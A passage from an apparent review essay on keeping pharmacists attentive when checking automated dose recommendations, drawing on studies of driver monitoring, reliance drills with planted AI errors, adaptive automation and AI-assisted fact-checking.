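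### A hand on the wheel and attention elsewhere

A companion study of another car shows that satisfying a sensor can be weak evidence of attention. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks. Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, also detected drivers' hands from the force on the wheel. Software updates during the project split the drivers into three groups that used different versions, and only the last version had warnings that escalated through colour and sound.

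The table gives the share of time on major roads that drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 people) | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| After the first update (10 people) | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| After both updates (9 people) | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

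The sharp increases with Pilot Assist in the first two rows are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in the top row used it for about an hour in total, and the ten in the middle row for about 36 minutes. The bottom row is more reliable because it covers nearly 26 hours with the system over the four weeks. Escalating warnings did not keep the nine drivers in this row from being distracted, but the warnings may not have caused the distraction, since this group also drove about twice as much as the others and its training had put more emphasis on the benefits of the automation.

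While using Pilot Assist, these nine people had both hands off the wheel only about 2% of the time, but they spent roughly a third of the time on something other than driving. They could meet the car's requirement almost continuously while doing something else.

A camera would catch some of this, because a driver handling a phone often looks at it. The two studies are therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a gaze-based trigger, but better evidence that people learn a fixed warning sequence quickly, since Mueller and colleagues saw behaviour change notably after the first week.

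The pharmacist's task also differs from the driver's, which limits the analogy. A driver has to stay attentive for hours, and a generous time limit offers a new chance to look away every few seconds. The pharmacist makes one comparison for each dose, which doesn't require hours of continuous attention. But 400 comparisons a day are enough repetition for any fixed routine to become automatic.

### Varying the rule and asking about the data

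A designer could vary the gate so that the pharmacist can't learn a fixed routine. The minimum viewing time might range from half a second to two seconds, or the required items might change from dose to dose. But random variation makes the interface harder to predict, and pilots in earlier studies distrusted systems whose rules they couldn't follow. It also doesn't prevent automatic looking, because the pharmacist can look at an item for any length of time without checking it.

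Variation that responds to behaviour is easier to justify. A pharmacist who has opened the gate 50 times in exactly the minimum time could face a stricter requirement, much as UN Regulation 171 suggests a longer look back for drivers who keep looking away. Mueller and colleagues similarly propose that warnings in cars take account of how often a driver has set them off and how far they have escalated. They also suspect that earlier warnings and faster escalation would leave less opportunity for distraction, but they did not test either idea.

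A prompt that asks a question about the data is harder to satisfy by staring. Asking for the filtration rate would expose a pharmacist who had not taken in the number, but people can copy a number without thinking about it. In the security-dialog experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, some people failed to recognise a publisher's name they had just typed. A better question would require the pharmacist to make the comparison, such as "What is the highest safe dose for this patient?" But software that could check the answer could also warn about the dose directly.

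The random questions suggested earlier, for doses where the pharmacist did look, could also help detect gaming and automatic looking. At 15 seconds each, 20 questions a day would take five minutes. The hospital could track the share of correct answers over several months. A decline would suggest that meeting the gaze criterion was becoming a less reliable sign of checking, even if pharmacists met it every time.

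Researchers have tested retyping and several kinds of reflective question in related tasks, with some success, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-written plans. Those experiments tested whether the questions directly improve judgement, not whether asking them occasionally keeps people from gaming a gaze trigger.

### Planted errors

Another approach is to test users' decisions. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations discreetly insert mistakes into an AI system's advice and see whether users reject them. The paper compares these *reliance drills* to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

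In the main example, an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error, small but important, and the software can block all sending during the drill so that no patient receives it. A doctor who tries to send the draft is told of the error at once. Doctors who keep missing them might take a course on staying vigilant, while widespread failures could justify changing the procedure or even withdrawing the system.

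A pharmacy drill would have to use doses that are normal for the drug and wrong only because of the patient's kidney function. Otherwise an experienced pharmacist might reject a dose because it looked odd, without opening the laboratory values. Looking at the kidney panel for three seconds without reading the values would not help anyone pass the drill.

If one recommendation in a thousand contained a planted error, a pharmacist who handles 400 recommendations a day would see about eight such errors in a month of 20 working days and 100 in a year. Eight are too few to judge an individual by, because a pharmacist who misses 20% of planted errors would still have about a one in six chance of catching all eight. Pooling results across a whole pharmacy would give a usable estimate much sooner and would avoid creating another score for individual staff.

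A missed error can also have several causes. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed 49% of unsafe orders when they had no alerts, so many of them would have failed a drill for reasons unrelated to the automation. A hospital would need to know how often its pharmacists catch the same errors without a recommendation.

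Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, too sceptical of good advice, or inclined to turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend debriefing people after each drill, keeping drills away from emergencies, and using a separate training environment where a mistake could be catastrophic. A planted dose that got past the block and reached a patient would be indefensible, so some hospitals may decide to use only simulated records. Pharmacists would then know they were being tested, and might check more carefully than usual.

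Hunter and colleagues report no trial of the drills. They show that a hidden instruction can make a language model give a convincing wrong answer to a medical exam question, but this establishes only that errors are easy to plant. For a first test, they suggest dividing at least about 150 medical students into three groups and having them answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors with feedback.

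A trial of the gaze gate would need to run for months, with planted dose errors throughout, because an hour would be too short to show whether people learn to recognise the drills or return to old habits between them. The most useful result would be the share of planted errors that pharmacists accepted after meeting the inspection criterion, and whether that share grew.

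## Changing the automation in response to gaze

In *adaptive automation*, a system adjusts its level of automation or its share of the work according to the state of the user or the task. For example, the dosing system might stop recommending a dose if the pharmacist had not looked at the kidney values. Gates, highlights and prompts leave the recommendation as it is and rely on the pharmacist to do something more.

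Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, distinguish adaptive automation from *adaptable* automation, in which only the user can change the automation. They list possible triggers for an adaptive system, including critical events, poor user performance, and physiological signals such as brain activity. Gaze falls under physiological signals.

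Some automation could respond to inattention by doing more. A car, for example, might take over the steering when the driver looks away. But the dosing system has to do less, or bring in someone else, because its own advice needs checking.

### Four changes to the dosing system

| What the system does | What follows for the pharmacist | Cost if the tracker missed a proper look |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the recommendation until the pharmacist has viewed the kidney values | Reads the values before seeing any dose | The advice comes late or not at all |
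| Shows the evidence without a recommended dose | Judges from the kidney values and the dosing reference | The pharmacist loses the advice for that patient |
| Returns the task for a while | Works out the next several doses alone | The pharmacist loses the advice for several patients |
| Sends the decision to a second person | Moves on to the next patient | A colleague repeats a finished check |

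Withholding the recommendation is similar to putting a gate on the Accept button, except that the pharmacist sees the kidney values before there is a dose to agree with. It also makes clear when to start counting fixations, because every fixation before the recommendation appears counts. As with a gate, a pharmacist who only wants the dose can still get it by looking at the values without taking them in.

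Returning the task to the user suits repeated lapses better than a single one. If a pharmacist had viewed the kidney values for only 30 of the last 50 doses that depended on them, the system might leave the next ten such doses to the pharmacist.

### Taking a task back for ten minutes

The idea of returning a task to the user comes from research on monitoring. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine display in a flight simulation while they steered and managed fuel by hand, over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The task stayed automated throughout for the comparison groups.

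All groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over the task for ten minutes detected significantly more failures once the automation was running again.

The manual period took up a ninth of the experiment. A ninth of the pharmacist's 400 daily doses is about 44, so if working out a dose took 30 seconds longer than checking one, the manual work would add 22 minutes a day. That is reasonable if the benefit lasts. But the scheduled handover improved monitoring without measuring anyone's attention, so a hospital would want to know how much better handovers would work if they were timed by eye tracking instead of a fixed schedule.

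The participants' task also differed from the pharmacist's because they had to notice, without being told, that the automation had failed. Missing such a failure is closer to an omission error than to accepting a wrong dose.

A later experiment casts some doubt on how long the benefit lasts. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 54 undergraduates four 25-minute sessions on a similar set of tasks. Half took back control for five minutes at a time, about every 20 minutes. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had control, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the earlier effect may be less robust than it looked. Jones could also have missed a modest benefit, because there were only nine people in each combination of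 group and reliability level.

### Switching by brain signals

Bailey and colleagues tested whether a physiological signal could be used to pick good moments to change the automation. Forty students did three tasks at once on a computer, and the analysis included 36 of them. They kept a drifting circle on a target, held two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for problems that the automation had failed to correct. The system switched the first task, tracking, between manual and automatic control.

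For half of the students, brain signals recorded by electrodes on the scalp controlled the switching, which was meant to hold engagement steady. Software calculated an engagement index, E = 20β/(α + θ), where α, β and θ are the shares of the signal's power in three frequency bands. It updated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of data and compared it with the student's own baseline.

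The other students were *yoked controls*. Each received the same switches at the same moments as a partner in the first group, whatever their own brain signals were. Both groups therefore had the same amount of manual work and disruption, so a difference between them would show the value of matching the switches to a student's own state.

In a second experiment with 40 new students (again, 36 analysed), half could press a key to automate the tracking for ten seconds, and each of the others received automation on the same schedule as a student in that group. The table gives the averages, where lower is better for the two kinds of error and for workload.

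| | Brain signals switch | Yoked to them | User switches | Yoked to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Brain-controlled switching made no significant difference to tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload. With about 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of around one standard deviation, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

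The one encouraging result was for recall. After each session, the screen went blank and students reported five readings from the surrounding displays, which Bailey and colleagues used to measure situation awareness. They had also divided students by a questionnaire on complacency towards automation, and they conclude in their abstract that complacent people had better awareness with the brain-based system. The interaction between complacency and group was significant (p = 0.015), but the contrasts they report show only that complacent students in the yoked group recalled less than the *less complacent* students in either group. They report no significant difference between complacent students with the brain-based system and complacent students without it, which their conclusion requires.

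Students who controlled the switching themselves had significantly more fuel error and a heavier workload than their yoked partners. Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to use the automation was an extra task. Most of these students used it only about 7% of the time.

Bailey and colleagues also compared the two experiments and found that workload was 20% lower with brain-controlled switching than with the key, which they treat as an advantage of the brain-based system. However, both yoked groups gave ratings close to those of the brain-controlled group, even though the switches were not matched to their state. The lower workload seems to have come from not having to decide when to switch, and switching on a simple timetable would also remove that decision. The finding is still a reason not to make pharmacists choose for each dose whether to hide the recommendation.

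The trigger was brain activity, so these results are weak evidence of how well gaze would work. The yoked design would still be easy to use with gaze. Each pharmacist whose gaze controlled the recommendations could be paired with one whose recommendations were hidden for the same doses, wherever that partner had looked. If both caught the same number of errors, the hospital could hide recommendations at random, without eye trackers.

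### Systems that use gaze, and studies that only record it

Few systems have changed the automation in response to gaze. *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, by Lyu, Li and Lee, describes one that Di Flumeri and colleagues built for air traffic control, the Vigilance and Attention Controller. It used brain signals and eye tracking to estimate how alert air traffic controllers were, and adjusted the automation accordingly. Lyu and colleagues say that it improved the controllers' performance. Because the system combined both kinds of signal, we can't credit that gain to gaze alone. The pharmacist's interface would also have to detect something narrower than vigilance, namely whether the pharmacist had read a particular value.

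In their own experiment, Lyu and colleagues recorded gaze but did not use it to control anything. Twenty-six students each made two flights in a Cessna simulator. On one flight, the autopilot flew for 42 minutes until the engine failed. On the other, the students also had to fly by hand for two minutes at the 10- and 30-minute marks. Because these handovers came at fixed times, this was not adaptive automation in the strict sense. Lyu and colleagues chose fixed times because there is still no precise method for telling when a pilot has lost track of what the aircraft is doing.

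After the engine failure, students who had flown by hand kept the aircraft steadier. Their average roll was 6.4 degrees, compared with 9.2 without the handovers (p = 0.036), and both pitch and roll fluctuated significantly less. Average pitch did not differ significantly. The improvement may be due to practice rather than attention, because the students had practised keeping the aircraft level during the four minutes of manual flight.

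The gaze data are more informative about monitoring. While the autopilot was flying, the 21 students with usable recordings glanced at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and roll, an average of 139 times on flights with handovers and 61 times on flights without them. The handovers seem to have made students look at the instruments more even when the automation had control. If pharmacists reacted similarly, working out a few doses by hand might get them back into the habit of opening the laboratory results, but neither this experiment nor the earlier ones tested that.

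How much people look at a system also depends on how much it needs watching. Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, had 80 students monitor an automated task for 90 minutes. The students looked at the task longer when the automation never worked than when it always did. A gaze trigger may therefore withdraw the automation most often when it is most reliable and its advice is most useful. But people are also more likely to miss a failure when the automation rarely fails. In the second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, students detected 80% of failures when the automation failed 10% of the time and 91% when it failed 35% of the time.

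A third kind of work has produced software and simulations. In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues describe ICUa, a platform they built around a simplified set of cockpit tasks much like the ones Bailey and colleagues used. Three software agents each monitor one task and the user's gaze, and a fourth measures performance. When a task needs attention, an agent can highlight it or display an arrow where the user is looking that points to the neglected component. ICUa responds to gaze in real time but does not change the user's share of the work. Durant and colleagues tried it on simulated users. It could serve as a test bed for adaptive automation if its agents could take over or return a task.

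### Showing the evidence without a verdict

The best evidence for any of the four changes comes from a fact-checking experiment that did not use eye tracking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. A second AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Over all 1,918 sentences, this system was right 87.7% of the time, while individuals working alone were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below that of people.

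Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups different parts of the system's output and left a tenth group without help. Each group had about 72 people. On those 280 sentences, showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right (p = 0.009). When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference.

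Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw them did significantly worse than people with no help. Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference in either case, so the selection seems to matter. Jain and colleagues note that the evidence may sometimes have been sound even when the verdict drawn from it was wrong, which would help explain why the evidence did no harm.

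The benefit depended on how practised people were. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task and scored 82.7% on the full set without help. The evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy. Pharmacists are highly practised at reading kidney values and already have them on the screen, so the evidence would probably help them less than it helped the raters in the earlier round. Removing the recommendation might still protect them from following a wrong one.

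Whether that is worth doing depends on how often the recommendation is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, people with only the evidence were about 7 percentage points less accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly than people who also saw its reasoning and verdict. Suppose that hiding a recommendation always costs 7 points when it is right and gains *g* points when it is wrong, and that the share of wrong recommendations is *e*. Counting all mistakes equally, hiding it pays only if

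e × g > (1 − e) × 7

If *g* were 30 points, the recommendation would have to be wrong more than 19% of the time. That is plausible for the sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was wrong about 40% of the time. For a dosing system that is right 98% of the time, *g* would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. The calculation would change if a hospital counted a harmful dose as far worse than a needless query to the doctor, but the hospital would still do better to hide only the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

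Gaze data might identify the pharmacists for whom hiding a wrong recommendation would make the most difference, because they were about to accept it without reading it. It doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, since a pharmacist's failure to look at the kidney values doesn't make the dose any less likely to be right. As with prompts, the system could use its own uncertainty to narrow down the doses and gaze to decide when to hide one.

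The same experiments offer some support for bringing in other people. In a further round with the evidence on display, individual raters judged 75.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several raters was right 84.5% of the time. One extra pharmacist would presumably add less than several extra raters did. Staff time also limits this option. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 116 of a day's 400 doses, and a one-minute second check of each would take almost two hours. Checking only the six or so flagged doses of the most dangerous drugs would take about six minutes a day.

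### Abrupt changes and lost advice

Gaze can meet a criterion and fail it again within a second. If the automation followed every such change, the recommendation would flicker on and off while the pharmacist tried to read it. Averaging over time helps, but when Bailey and colleagues used a 20-second window, the tracking task still stayed automatic for only about ten seconds at a time. They suspect that their participants found the transitions hard to manage, especially those who had to start them themselves. Unlike a cockpit, a pharmacy has natural breaks, so the system could set its level of automation when a record opens and keep it until the pharmacist has finished with that patient.

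The screen layout should also stay the same. Durant and colleagues cite evidence that moving parts of a display impairs performance, because people remember where things are. A withheld recommendation should leave an empty box in its usual place, with a line such as "Dose appears after today's kidney result." The pharmacist can then see the rule, which matters because users tend to dislike adaptation they can't predict. The rule based on the last 50 doses would be harder to understand, since a pharmacist could lose the recommendations even while treating the current patient carefully.

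Misreading a user's gaze does more harm when the system withholds advice than when it shows a prompt. A pharmacist can dismiss a mistaken prompt with one click, but can't use advice that the system has withheld. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed far more unsafe orders without alerts than with correct alerts, so removing good advice could cause more errors than it prevents. A pharmacist whose glasses interfere with the tracker would lose that advice repeatedly.

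The system can avoid most of this loss by delaying its advice instead of dropping it. The pharmacist enters a dose, and the system compares it with the dose it calculated. If the two agree, the order goes through. Otherwise, the screen shows both doses beside the kidney values, and the pharmacist chooses between them. If the eye tracker makes an error, the pharmacist loses the time it takes to work out one dose, but the software's calculation still protects the patient.
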